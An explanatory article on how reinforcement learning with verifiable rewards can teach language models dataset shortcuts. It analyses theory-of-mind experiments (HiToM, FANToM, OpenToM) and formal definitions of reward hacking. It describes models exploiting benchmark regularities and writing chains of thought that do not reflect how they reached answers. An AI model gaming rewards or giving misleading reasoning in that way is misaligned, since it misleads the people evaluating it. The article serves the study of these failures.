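# Reinforcement learning that exploits statistical regularities in its training data

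## What a reward for correct answers can teach

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program (the verifier) compares it with the known solution, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that pass. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, where answers are easy to check.

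The reward depends on the model's answer, not on how the model reaches it. Suppose that in 95% of a set of arithmetic word problems, the answer happens to equal the sum of all the numbers in the text. A model can earn nearly the full reward by adding up every number, even when the problem calls for subtraction. This pattern is a statistical regularity, a property of the dataset that predicts the right answer without requiring the skill the questions are meant to test. The rule "add everything" is a shortcut, an answering rule that relies on the regularity and fails where the regularity is absent. Such a model does very well on in-distribution questions, which share the source, template and format of the training questions, but badly on out-of-distribution (OOD) questions, which test the same skill with a different source, template or format.

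Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, reported that prolonged RLVR training has this effect on a small model learning theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. They described the model as "hacking" the statistical patterns of its training data. How far their finding extends, and what role the length of training plays, depends on how a reward changes the model.

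### From a checked answer to an updated model

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. The established method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three stages (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Developers first fine-tune the language model on good examples, then fit a separate reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, and finally train the language model to score well with that reward model. RLVR keeps the last stage but replaces the learned reward model with a fixed check, which gives a response a set reward if it is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise.

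In a training step, the model receives a question and samples several complete responses, called rollouts. Each rollout usually contains a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text before the final answer. The verifier picks out each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm converts these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than some baseline. It then raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.

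A common way of computing the advantage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each rollout only with the other rollouts to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, while μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in its group. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on group size and on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 when averaging the squared deviations gives +1.62 and −0.54.

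This calculation doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer. If one of the two right rollouts came from working through the story and the other from adding up the numbers, both get +1.73. In the basic version of GRPO, every token (word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a rollout with nineteen lines of good reasoning and a mistake in the twentieth gets −0.58 on all twenty lines.

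The size of the advantage also varies with difficulty. When only 1 rollout in 8 is right, it gets +2.65. When 7 are right, each gets just +0.38. When all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the extra weight on questions with little variation as a bias of the method, and mentions a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation, which would weaken the signal from rare successes. Rare successes are the worrying ones for shortcuts because, on a problem that the model seldom solves by reasoning, a single rollout that adds up the numbers may be the only right one in its group, and it then gets the largest advantage possible in a group of that size.

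Developers adopted rule-based checking partly because they considered it safe. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls it "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an influential reasoning model, the developers combined rewards for accuracy and for following the format. They left out neural reward models because they had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists only one failure mode for RLVR, a solution that passes verification without being genuinely correct. The word problems are a counterexample, because the verifier makes no errors and every rewarded answer is correct, yet the model has not learned to read a word problem.

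### A toy model of a shortcut taking over

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how this can unfold over time. On each question, a policy (a model seen as a set of probabilities over what it might do) uses the shortcut with probability $p$ and reasoning with probability $1-p$. The shortcut is right 95% of the time on training questions and 25% of the time on OOD questions. Reasoning is right 45% of the time on both.

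The expected reward in training is therefore $0.95p + 0.45(1-p)$. Let a single adjustable parameter θ set the probability through $p = \text{sigmoid}(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Then the expected reward rises with θ at the rate

$$p(1-p)(0.95-0.45)$$

and each training step adds this rate, times a learning rate of 0.1, to θ. Starting from $p$ = 0.05 gives the following course.

| Training step | Shortcut use | Training accuracy | OOD accuracy |
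|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 47.5% | 44% |
| 250 | 11% | 50% | 43% |
| 500 | 51% | 70% | 35% |
| 750 | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 92.5% | 26% |

The model's use of the shortcut hardly changes for the first 250 steps. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is small, because the model has to use the shortcut before training can reinforce it. At 5%, about two thirds of groups of 8 rollouts contain no shortcut. As the shortcut becomes more common, training reinforces it more often, so its use grows faster. Growth slows again near the end, when few rollouts without the shortcut remain for comparison.

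At step 250, the run shows a small gain in training and an OOD loss of about one point, which is too small to detect on a test of 300 questions, where the standard error is nearly three points. By step 1,000, the gain is 45 points and the loss is 18. The incentive was the same throughout, and the larger effects came only from more training steps. If the shortcut starts at 1% instead of 5%, it needs about 2,160 steps to reach half of all responses, so a short run without visible harm is weak evidence about a long one. The toy model also has no repeated questions, so fresh questions with the same regularity would have the same effect as more epochs (passes through the same training set). An experiment has to separate these two effects before any harm can be attributed to repetition.

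Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a more general version. They treat reasoning as a choice among patterns, each with a fixed success rate, and show that in this setting RLVR ends up choosing the pattern that succeeds most often. Trained models also shifted towards their more successful patterns on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems, while the success rate within a pattern sometimes hardly changed. The shift can take very long if the best pattern starts out rare and a second-best pattern also beats the model's average. In that case, their bound on the time required can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern's initial share shrinks. The patterns they studied were ordinary strategies, such as checking a result after each step, but the argument uses only the success rate on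 the training questions, so it applies equally to shortcuts.

The toy model omits a standard penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Chen and colleagues give a formula for where training settles under such a penalty. With the toy model's numbers, the final odds of using the shortcut are the starting odds times $e^{0.5/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty. They cite 0.001 as a typical value for β, which is too small to make a practical difference here. Limiting the shortcut to one response in eight would take a β of about 0.5, which would also limit improvements in reasoning.

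The most important assumption is that reasoning stays at 45%. In real training it may improve, which would narrow the gap between the two success rates and so weaken the pull towards the shortcut. If reasoning has its own adjustable parameter and its gains carry over fully to OOD questions, the outcome depends on how fast it improves. At the same learning rate as the choice between the two rules, reasoning reaches 95% after about 270 steps, shortcut use never gets much above 6%, and OOD accuracy climbs to about 91%. At a tenth of that rate, OOD accuracy rises from 44% to about 62% near step 500, then falls back to about 44% by step 1,000, while training accuracy climbs throughout, to about 90%. Only rollouts that use reasoning can improve it, and they become fewer as the shortcut spreads. An experimenter who tested the slower-learning model only before and after training would conclude that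 it had learned nothing transferable, although its reasoning had improved before the shortcut replaced it.

### Four signs of a real gain

Both a shortcut and a real gain would raise a model's in-distribution score. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could have used shape, size or position alone to classify new pictures of the same kind perfectly. The network had learned position, but this became clear only when it was tested on pictures with the objects moved.

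The most widely used sign of a real gain is therefore transfer to differently built questions. *DeepSeekMath* is an example, although it used a learned reward model instead of the program that RLVR uses to check answers. The model was trained on questions related to two collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and it also improved on every other benchmark tried. Such broad transfer is hard to explain by a quirk of two datasets, but it does not prove that the model can now solve problems that were beyond it before. The paper reports no rise in pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, and concludes that training mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

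Transfer tests can overestimate or underestimate a model's skill. A model may pass without the skill because the new questions happen to share the old regularity. Geirhos and colleagues cite the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense designed to be free of shortcuts, in which researchers later found more shortcuts than expected. A model that has the skill may also fail because the format is new, for instance if it has only practised multiple choice and now has to produce a list. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests that have a clear shift from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and are hard enough that most current models struggle.

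An easier check is to change details that should not matter, such as the characters' names, the type of fruit or the order of two sentences, and see whether the answer stays the same. This catches a model that has memorised particular wordings, but not one that has learned to "add everything", because none of these edits touches the numbers. Exposing that rule requires adding an irrelevant number, such as the shopkeeper's age. A stable answer can even be a sign of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "excessive invariance" for networks that ignore nearly everything a person would rely on, and such a model passes most stability tests.

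So the reverse test is also needed, in which changing a fact that matters should change the answer accordingly. If "buys three more" becomes "eats three", a model that adds everything will get the answer wrong. Changing "three" to "five" in the original problem also changes the right answer, but the same model would still get it right by adding. An edit is informative only where the shortcut and the skill lead to different answers, so the tester needs some idea of what the shortcut might be. Vision researchers do this with cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant.

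A chain of thought can reveal a lot about how a model reached its answer. For example, a model that writes "3 + 4 + 52" when 52 is the shopkeeper's age is clearly adding an irrelevant number. But a model can also write plausible steps around an answer that it reached in some other way, and a reward for the final answer does not prevent this. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods, distinguishes such outcome rewards from process rewards, which score the intermediate steps. Scoring steps is also error-prone. According to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a large collection of step-by-step judgments by trained annotators, are wrong. A model may also do part of the work without writing it down, so a flawed chain does not rule out a real gain.

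A case that rests on only one of these signs is weak, because each has gaps that another can cover. It also helps to test the dataset, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend doing so with a simple baseline that cannot have the skill being tested. If a ten-line program that adds numbers scores 95%, a model's 92% on the same questions is no evidence that it reads them.

### Hacking, misgeneralization, overfitting or shortcut

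Shortcut learning is much older than language models. Animal psychologists call it unintended cue learning, and Geirhos and colleagues retell the story of rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. Medical researchers found the same problem in a network that appeared to detect pneumonia on X-rays but partly relied on recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard case in reinforcement learning, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent could run past it to the end.

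The cases that concern RLVR have gone by several names, and the names suggest different repairs. Sarangi and Salam's word, hacking, recalls reward hacking, for which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, typically the true one and a proxy that stands in for it. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if there are two policies π and π′ that the functions rank in opposite orders:

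$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. Their example is a robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, and the owner's true preference is the other way round.

Whether the word problems fit this definition depends on the choice of environment. If the environment consists of the training questions, the verifier's reward and the true reward are the same function, so there is no hacking. If it also includes OOD questions, we can treat the training reward as a proxy that gives them no credit, like the rooms that earned no reward. In the toy model, a policy that always uses the shortcut then scores higher under the proxy, while one that always reasons scores higher under the true reward once OOD questions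 make up more than five sevenths of the total. At an even split, the shortcut policy still scores higher under both, with 60% against 45% under the true reward. The formal definition therefore allows the word problems to be called hacking but does not require it. It also allows the label in many other cases, because Skalse and colleagues prove that if all stochastic policies are allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only in trivial cases.

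*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a rival definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If OOD accuracy is the measure of true reward, the toy model's fall from 44% to 26% counts as reward hacking, but a run in which OOD accuracy stays flat does not.

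Current writing on RLVR uses the term "reward hacking" more narrowly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) ties it to imperfect verifiers that reward incorrect responses. This is a good reason to avoid the term here, because a developer who hears it will try to repair the verifier. In these cases the reward is correct on every training item, and the fault lies in the choice of items.

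Goal misgeneralization fits that description better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines it as a failure in which a system trained with correct feedback keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. In one example, an agent in a game collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, while agents trained on longer episodes did not. The remedy was more varied training situations, as it was in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure less frequent.

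But their definition also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would make it perform well. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. A small model that adds up numbers because it cannot follow the story does not meet this condition. A drop in OOD accuracy alone does not show whether the model could follow the story, so finding out takes a separate experiment.

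Sarangi and Salam also use the term "narrow overfitting". In the strict sense, which Geirhos and colleagues use, an overfitted model gets its training questions right and fails on fresh questions from the same source. A model that adds everything also gets the fresh questions right, so it is not overfitted in this sense, and the usual precautions against overfitting do not help. More questions from the same template carry the same regularity, and stopping when the score on held-out questions peaks does not help if those questions come from the same template. In the toy model with fixed reasoning, that score is highest at the last step, where OOD accuracy is lowest.

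Shortcut learning is the existing term that fits best. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind but fails on data of a different kind, and they leave open whether the model could have done better. They count reward hacking as the form that shortcuts take in reinforcement learning, which may explain why the two terms get confused. The term's drawback is that it is broad. It doesn't refer to rewards or time, so it applies equally to an image classifier trained on labelled photographs and a language model after many epochs of RLVR.

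## The theory-of-mind experiment that reported the effect

A few months before Sarangi and Salam's paper of July 2025, *TOM-RL* (2025) reported that a model with 7 billion parameters reached 84.5% on HiToM, a theory-of-mind benchmark, after reinforcement learning on 3,200 questions. It outscored much larger models such as GPT-4o and also did well on datasets it had not trained on. Sarangi and Salam trained a model of the same size with a similar method. Their model learned its training benchmarks just as well, but it did no better than before training on a benchmark from another source.

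### Stories about false beliefs

Most theory-of-mind benchmarks derive from the Sally-Anne test for children, in which Anne moves an object while Sally is away and the child has to work out that Sally doesn't know. For example, Emma, Jack and Noah are in the kitchen, and the pear is in the red box. Emma leaves. Jack moves the pear to the blue box and leaves. Noah then moves it to the green box.

The question "Where is the pear really?" has order zero because it involves no beliefs, and the answer is the green box. "Where does Jack think the pear is?" is a first-order question, and the answer is the blue box. "Where does Jack think Emma thinks the pear is?" is second-order, and the answer is the red box, because Jack saw Emma leave before he moved the pear. "Where does Noah think Jack thinks Emma thinks the pear is?" is third-order, and the answer is again the red box. A model that always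 gives the pear's real location gets all three belief questions wrong.

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to generate such stories from a template. Five characters enter a room, and each in turn may move the object before leaving. A story has one to three of these rounds. In half of the stories, characters also make deceptive announcements, and fixed rules determine who believes them. Each story has one multiple-choice question at every order from zero to four, and the program works out the right answers by tracking the characters' actions.

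Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, used conversations instead, because written stories tend to contain giveaways such as a remark that Carlos did not see something. Their dataset has 256 conversations that people join and leave. In one, Kailey goes for coffee and doesn't hear that Linda's dog is a golden retriever. One question asks what breed Kailey would think the dog is, and the two options are that she believes it is a golden retriever or that she does not know. Another asks for a list of everyone who knows the breed.

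*Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) generates the ExploreToM stories with a search program that builds plots action by action and prioritizes those that seem likely to lead to questions a given model gets wrong. *OpenToM* (2024) contains 696 narratives, 100 of them extra-long. Its questions have two or three possible answers, so guessing gets between 33% and 50% of them right.

### Seven models from three datasets

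Sarangi and Salam started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it with REINFORCE++, a method similar to GRPO that standardises rewards across a whole batch of questions instead of across the responses to one question. A response earned 0.1 for following the required format and 1 for a correct answer. They took 900 training questions each from HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM and trained seven models: one on each dataset, one on each pair and one on all three. Every run lasted ten epochs, so training on one dataset covered 9,000 questions, counting repeats, and training on all three covered 27,000.

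The experiment kept three sets of questions out of training. The OpenToM questions came from a new source. FANToM's list questions covered the same kind of conversation as the training questions, but in a new format. HiToM's fourth-order questions used the same template and format as the training questions, but with more deeply nested beliefs.

For comparison, they used the untrained model with a prompt asking for a chain of thought. Without the prompt, the untrained model scores 55.3% on OpenToM and 29.6% on the list questions, and all seven trained models beat it on both. With only that baseline, they could have reported gains of 11 to 16 points on the list questions. But the prompt alone raises the untrained model's scores to 59.2% and 43.0%, which leaves almost no gain to attribute to the training.

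The table gives the accuracy of each model in percent, with scores on the datasets it trained on in bold.

| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM, two options | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompted) | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| HiToM | **82.9** | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | **91.5** | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | **85.1** | 60.0 | 43.2 |
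| HiToM, FANToM | **71.7** | **93.0** | 59.5 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| HiToM, ExploreToM | **81.2** | 24.0 | **83.2** | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| FANToM, ExploreToM | 42.5 | **91.0** | **79.0** | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | **81.2** | **92.0** | **81.1** | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Training on a dataset raised the score on that dataset by between 21 and 66 points, but hardly any of this gain carried over to other datasets. Training on HiToM didn't improve the score on ExploreToM, or vice versa. The model trained on all three datasets did no better on OpenToM than the models trained on one.

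The OpenToM scores lie between 56.9% and 61.8%, against 59.2% without training. With about 600 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of nearly 3, so none of the seven models differs detectably from the baseline. The test was large enough to detect a gain of ten points but could easily miss a gain of three or four. The models also had room to improve, since small models can score far above 60% on OpenToM. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, from 56.7% to 93.0%, though this is evidence of transfer only if the training left out OpenToM.

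### A two-option question with a score below guessing

The untrained model scored 27.0% on FANToM's two-option questions, below the 50% that guessing would give, because the wrong option is always the full fact, which the model has just read in the conversation. The right option is always the character's limited view, so a model that repeats what it has read gets every question wrong. Many of the models that Kim and colleagues tested in 2023 also scored around or below 50%.

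Kim and colleagues designed the options this way so that matching words would lead a model to the wrong answer. The wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones do. But they did not intend FANToM for training, where the design creates another shortcut. A model can earn the full reward on these questions by always choosing the option that credits the character with less knowledge. The score of 91.5% may therefore have required no tracking of who heard what. Sarangi and Salam did not test whether their model used this rule, but it would fit their results on the list questions, where the rule does not help.

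On those lists, the model trained only on FANToM scored 40.9%, about 2 points below the untrained one. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it had learned a rigid response to one type of question, and had not learned to represent the characters' beliefs in a way it could use for another. However, Kim and colleagues mark a whole list wrong if one name is missing or extra, so a model that became somewhat better at tracking knowledge might score only slightly higher.

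Training did change how the model handled lists, but the averages barely show it because a gain on one type of question nearly cancelled out a loss on the other. Half of the list questions ask who could answer a question about the conversation, so the model must first find the answer itself. The other half state the fact and ask who knows it. After training on all three datasets, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 34.8% where the model had to find the fact, and rose from 38.0% to 48.8% where the question supplied it. The published percentages suggest there were about 250 questions of each type, which makes both changes larger than chance would usually produce.

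Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already produced a pattern similar to RLVR's, with good scores on one question type but lower scores on related ones. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, on part of FANToM and tested it on conversations about new topics. It came close to human scores on individual question types, but it answered all the questions about the same piece of information correctly in only 53.7% of cases, compared with 87.5% for people.

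The largest drop in the table is also on FANToM, from 27.0% to 14.5% after training on ExploreToM. If the test had 200 questions, as the percentages suggest, this drop is about three standard errors. The score also fell, to 18.5%, after training on HiToM. This may be because every HiToM answer is the name of a container, never a statement that a character does not know, which could make a model favour definite facts. But the model trained on both datasets scored 24.0%, close to where it started. If practice on either dataset did lasting harm, practice on both should have done at least as much. With only one score for each mix, it is hard to separate the effect of the data from random variation between runs.

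### What the extra epochs did

The claim about prolonged training rests on plots of accuracy after each epoch. Accuracy on the training benchmarks climbs throughout, while accuracy on the OOD benchmarks stays mostly level. Sarangi and Salam report "no change, or degradation" in OOD performance in their abstract, but when discussing the plots they describe curves that "stay stagnant with no significant changes". The plots support the second description better.

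A flat curve is much weaker evidence against long training than a falling one, because it shows only that the later epochs did no more harm on those tests than the early ones. In the toy model with fixed reasoning, OOD accuracy fell because the model used its shortcut on OOD questions too. If a rule depends on HiToM's wording, the model may never apply it to OpenToM, and its score there will stay the same however well it has learned the rule. A real skill that works on only one kind of story would also produce a flat curve.

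For each model in the main table, Sarangi and Salam chose the checkpoint (a saved version from some point in the run) with the best validation score. The scores of 82.9% for HiToM and 91.5% for FANToM may therefore come from different epochs, so the table compares training mixes rather than short runs with long ones. It does show a drop on FANToM after training on ExploreToM, but it doesn't show whether the drop came early or late in the run.

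The experiment also cannot separate the effect of repeating questions from the effect of the amount of training, because it has no run in which every question is new. HiToM's program could have generated 9,000 different questions for a single pass, and they would have had the same regularities because they share a template.

In July 2026, Sarangi and Salam (2026) released a later version of the work under a more cautious title, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* They kept the main conclusion that small models struggle to acquire a general theory of mind through RLVR, but the abstract no longer states that prolonged training leads to hacking. Instead, they report that even where OOD scores improve, the gains occur "unpredictably across the training run" and do not extend to other OOD benchmarks. They now call the learned behaviour "likely" a form of narrow overfitting.

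When a score with a standard error of 2 points is measured again after every epoch, some epochs will look better by chance, so unpredictable gains are to be expected. Unstable training could also cause them. Repeating each run with several random seeds (the numbers that fix the order of questions and the sampling of responses) would separate these explanations, because a real effect of duration should appear at roughly the same stage in most runs. The 2025 table gives only one score for each model and test, without any measure of variation between runs.

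### Higher scores on harder questions

Sarangi and Salam consider the results by belief order their most compelling evidence of hacking. They trained separate models on different belief orders from HiToM and tested each model on orders one to four. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Orders in training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
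| 1 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 59.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| 4 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 62.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| 1 to 4 | 63.3 | 71.7 | 85.8 | 94.2 |

The untrained model gets worse from the first order to the third. Its slight improvement on the fourth is within chance, since the percentages fit a test of 120 questions per order, with a standard error of about 4 points. The model trained on orders one to three instead improves with every order and scores highest, 94.2%, on fourth-order questions, which it was not trained on.

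Sarangi and Salam call this an inverted difficulty curve. They argue that working through nested beliefs should get harder with each level because there is more to keep track of, so a model that makes fewer mistakes at higher orders is probably not working through the beliefs. They suspect it has found some property of HiToM's template that predicts the answer and is more pronounced in the higher-order questions.

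A less careful experimenter, who trained on orders one to three and held out only the fourth, would have counted the rise from 34.2% to 94.2% as a success on unseen questions that are supposed to be harder. *TOM-RL* lists success on higher-order problems among its evidence of robust generalization. But HiToM's program writes the fourth-order questions from the same template as the others, so they can contain the same regularities. The headline score of 82.9% on HiToM includes the fourth order, and the average on the three orders in training is 79.2%.

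The argument depends on higher-order questions being harder, and the evidence for this is mixed. He and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply with order in the untrained models they tested on HiToM, and *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) cites earlier findings that both people and language models have more trouble with higher-order tasks. On FANToM, however, Kim and colleagues found that most models did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones. One version of GPT-4 got 63.0% of the second-order questions right and 49.1% of the first-order ones. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) argues that HiToM and FANToM are hard mainly because they involve complex reasoning, not because they require theory of mind. If so, belief order is a poor measure of how much theory of mind a question requires.

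Another reason for doubt is that even a sound method might make fewer mistakes at higher orders, because naming more characters can shorten the part of the story that matters. In the kitchen story, working out where Noah thinks the pear is requires following every move, but the third-order question about Noah, Jack and Emma depends only on where the pear was when Emma left, at the very beginning. The inverted curve alone therefore does not prove that the model uses a shortcut.

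The models trained on a single order provide stronger evidence. Training only on fourth-order questions raised the fourth-order score from 34.2% to 85.8% but lowered the first-order score from 65.8% to 35.0%. A model that can work out a chain of four beliefs should also be able to work out one. The model may still have had this skill but learned to treat every question as deeply nested. If so, its first-order score should recover quickly after a little training on first-order questions. Even then, a rule that gives wrong answers to the simplest belief questions is not what the benchmark was meant to teach.

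This does not apply to the model trained on orders one to three, which improved on first-order questions as well. However, it scored 94.2% on fourth-order questions and 73.3% on first-order questions. HiToM has a question at every order for each story. If the test kept that design, the model answered the fourth-order question correctly and the first-order question incorrectly in at least 20.9% of the stories. He and colleagues anticipated this problem and also reported joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also answers every lower-order question about the same story correctly. The model's joint accuracy on fourth-order questions could not have exceeded 73.3%.

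The result for the model trained on orders one and two is harder to interpret. It gained 40 points on the third order and 28 on the fourth without training on either, and its accuracy falls as the order rises, as expected of a model that reasons. It may have learned part of the intended skill, or a shortcut that works less well at higher orders. Accuracy would fall in either case, so this pattern does not guarantee that the model's reasoning improved.

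Sarangi and Salam never identified the property they believed the model was exploiting. They suggest that the ambiguity of social reasoning might make its benchmarks easier to exploit than those for logic. This explanation doesn't fit HiToM, whose stories follow a fixed template and whose answers follow from stated rules. The template is a more likely source of the exploitable property. Each story has five characters, and a fourth-order question names four of them. If the program that generates the questions picks these characters at random, the first character to leave is named in four out of five fourth-order questions, but in only one out of five first-order questions. That character saw only the earliest moves, so the right answers to higher-order questions may more often be containers from early in the story.

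He and colleagues had looked for a bias of this sort. In older datasets, the right answer was always one of the last two containers, or one of the only two. They reported that HiToM's right answers were spread fairly evenly over the four quarters of a story, at 28.7%, 27.2%, 18.8% and 25.3%. But these figures combine all the orders, so a bias towards later containers at lower orders could hide a strong bias towards early ones at the fourth order. An easy way to check would have been to test a simple program that picks a container by its position, separately for each order. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* later examined theory-of-mind datasets systematically for shortcuts and found tasks on which a model could reach up to 99% accuracy by exploiting them.

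## The answering rule hidden in the theory-of-mind datasets

A month after *TOM-RL* appeared, the same research group released a revised version with a more sceptical title, *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The group kept the 84.5% score on HiToM but no longer took such scores as proof of theory of mind.

They had trained five versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for two epochs on 3,200 questions. Of these, 2,000 came from HiToM's story generator and went up to the third order, and 1,200 came from ExploreToM. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on 600 new fourth-order questions from the HiToM generator.

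| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 1.5B | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3B | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7B | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| 7B, long-context version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

GPT-4o got 46.2% on the same questions. Lu and colleagues count the gains as generalization because the training questions went no higher than the third order. But after reinforcement learning, the smallest model did as well as a model with fourteen times as many parameters, which is odd if the questions require tracking four nested beliefs.

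In earlier work on mathematics, responses tended to get longer as accuracy rose. Here, the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer wrote much less after training. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse", meaning that accuracy rises while the chain of thought becomes short and nearly meaningless. The 1.5B model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its accuracy on HiToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. In one printed example, the 0.5B model's entire chain of thought is "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, followed by the right answer. It's hard to believe that a model this small tracks four nested beliefs internally when it couldn't do so in writing.

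The 7B models kept writing at length, and Lu and colleagues believe these models learned real belief tracking. As evidence, they gave the long-context model's chains of thought to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. With the concluding sentence removed, accuracy was still 77.3%. However, a chain can state the answer before its last sentence. In the chain they print, the model writes early on that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope, which is the answer to the whole question, so GPT-4o-mini could have copied it.

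Supervised fine-tuning makes the written reasoning look even less important. Lu and colleagues trained the same models to give only the answers, and they did about as well as with reinforcement learning. With only 800 training questions, the 7B model still reached 88.8% on fourth-order questions. (It also lost nearly all its ability to solve school mathematics problems, which reinforcement learning left intact.) This shows that a model can do well on these benchmarks without writing out any reasoning. It doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because a model trained only on answers might develop its own internal way of tracking beliefs.

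Lu and colleagues had already found one regularity while preparing their data. In ExploreToM, the right answer is "yes" for 22% of all questions and "no" for 4%, so a model that always answers "yes" gets about 85% of the yes/no questions right. Preliminary runs suggested that this bias kept models from learning correct reasoning, so Lu and colleagues left the yes/no questions out of training. They suspected that the story templates contained other patterns, but didn't identify one for HiToM.

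### The first person to leave

Jike Zhong and colleagues found the rule and published it in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Co-author Shao-Yuan Lo describes how they found it in slides for a 2026 talk, *擺脫學習偷吃步* (roughly, "Shaking Off Shortcut Learning"). According to the slides, the group first reproduced the results of Lu and colleagues, then noticed that trained models did better on the fourth order than on lower orders, while untrained models did not. This is the same inverted curve that made Sarangi and Salam suspicious. In the group's own training run on HiToM, the model scored above 95% on the third and fourth orders and 89.5% on the first and second.

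According to Zhong and colleagues, a manual check of the questions found a rule for answering them, which is to give the object's location when the "outermost agent" leaves, regardless of what happens afterwards. They report that this rule correctly answers 95% of HiToM questions, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

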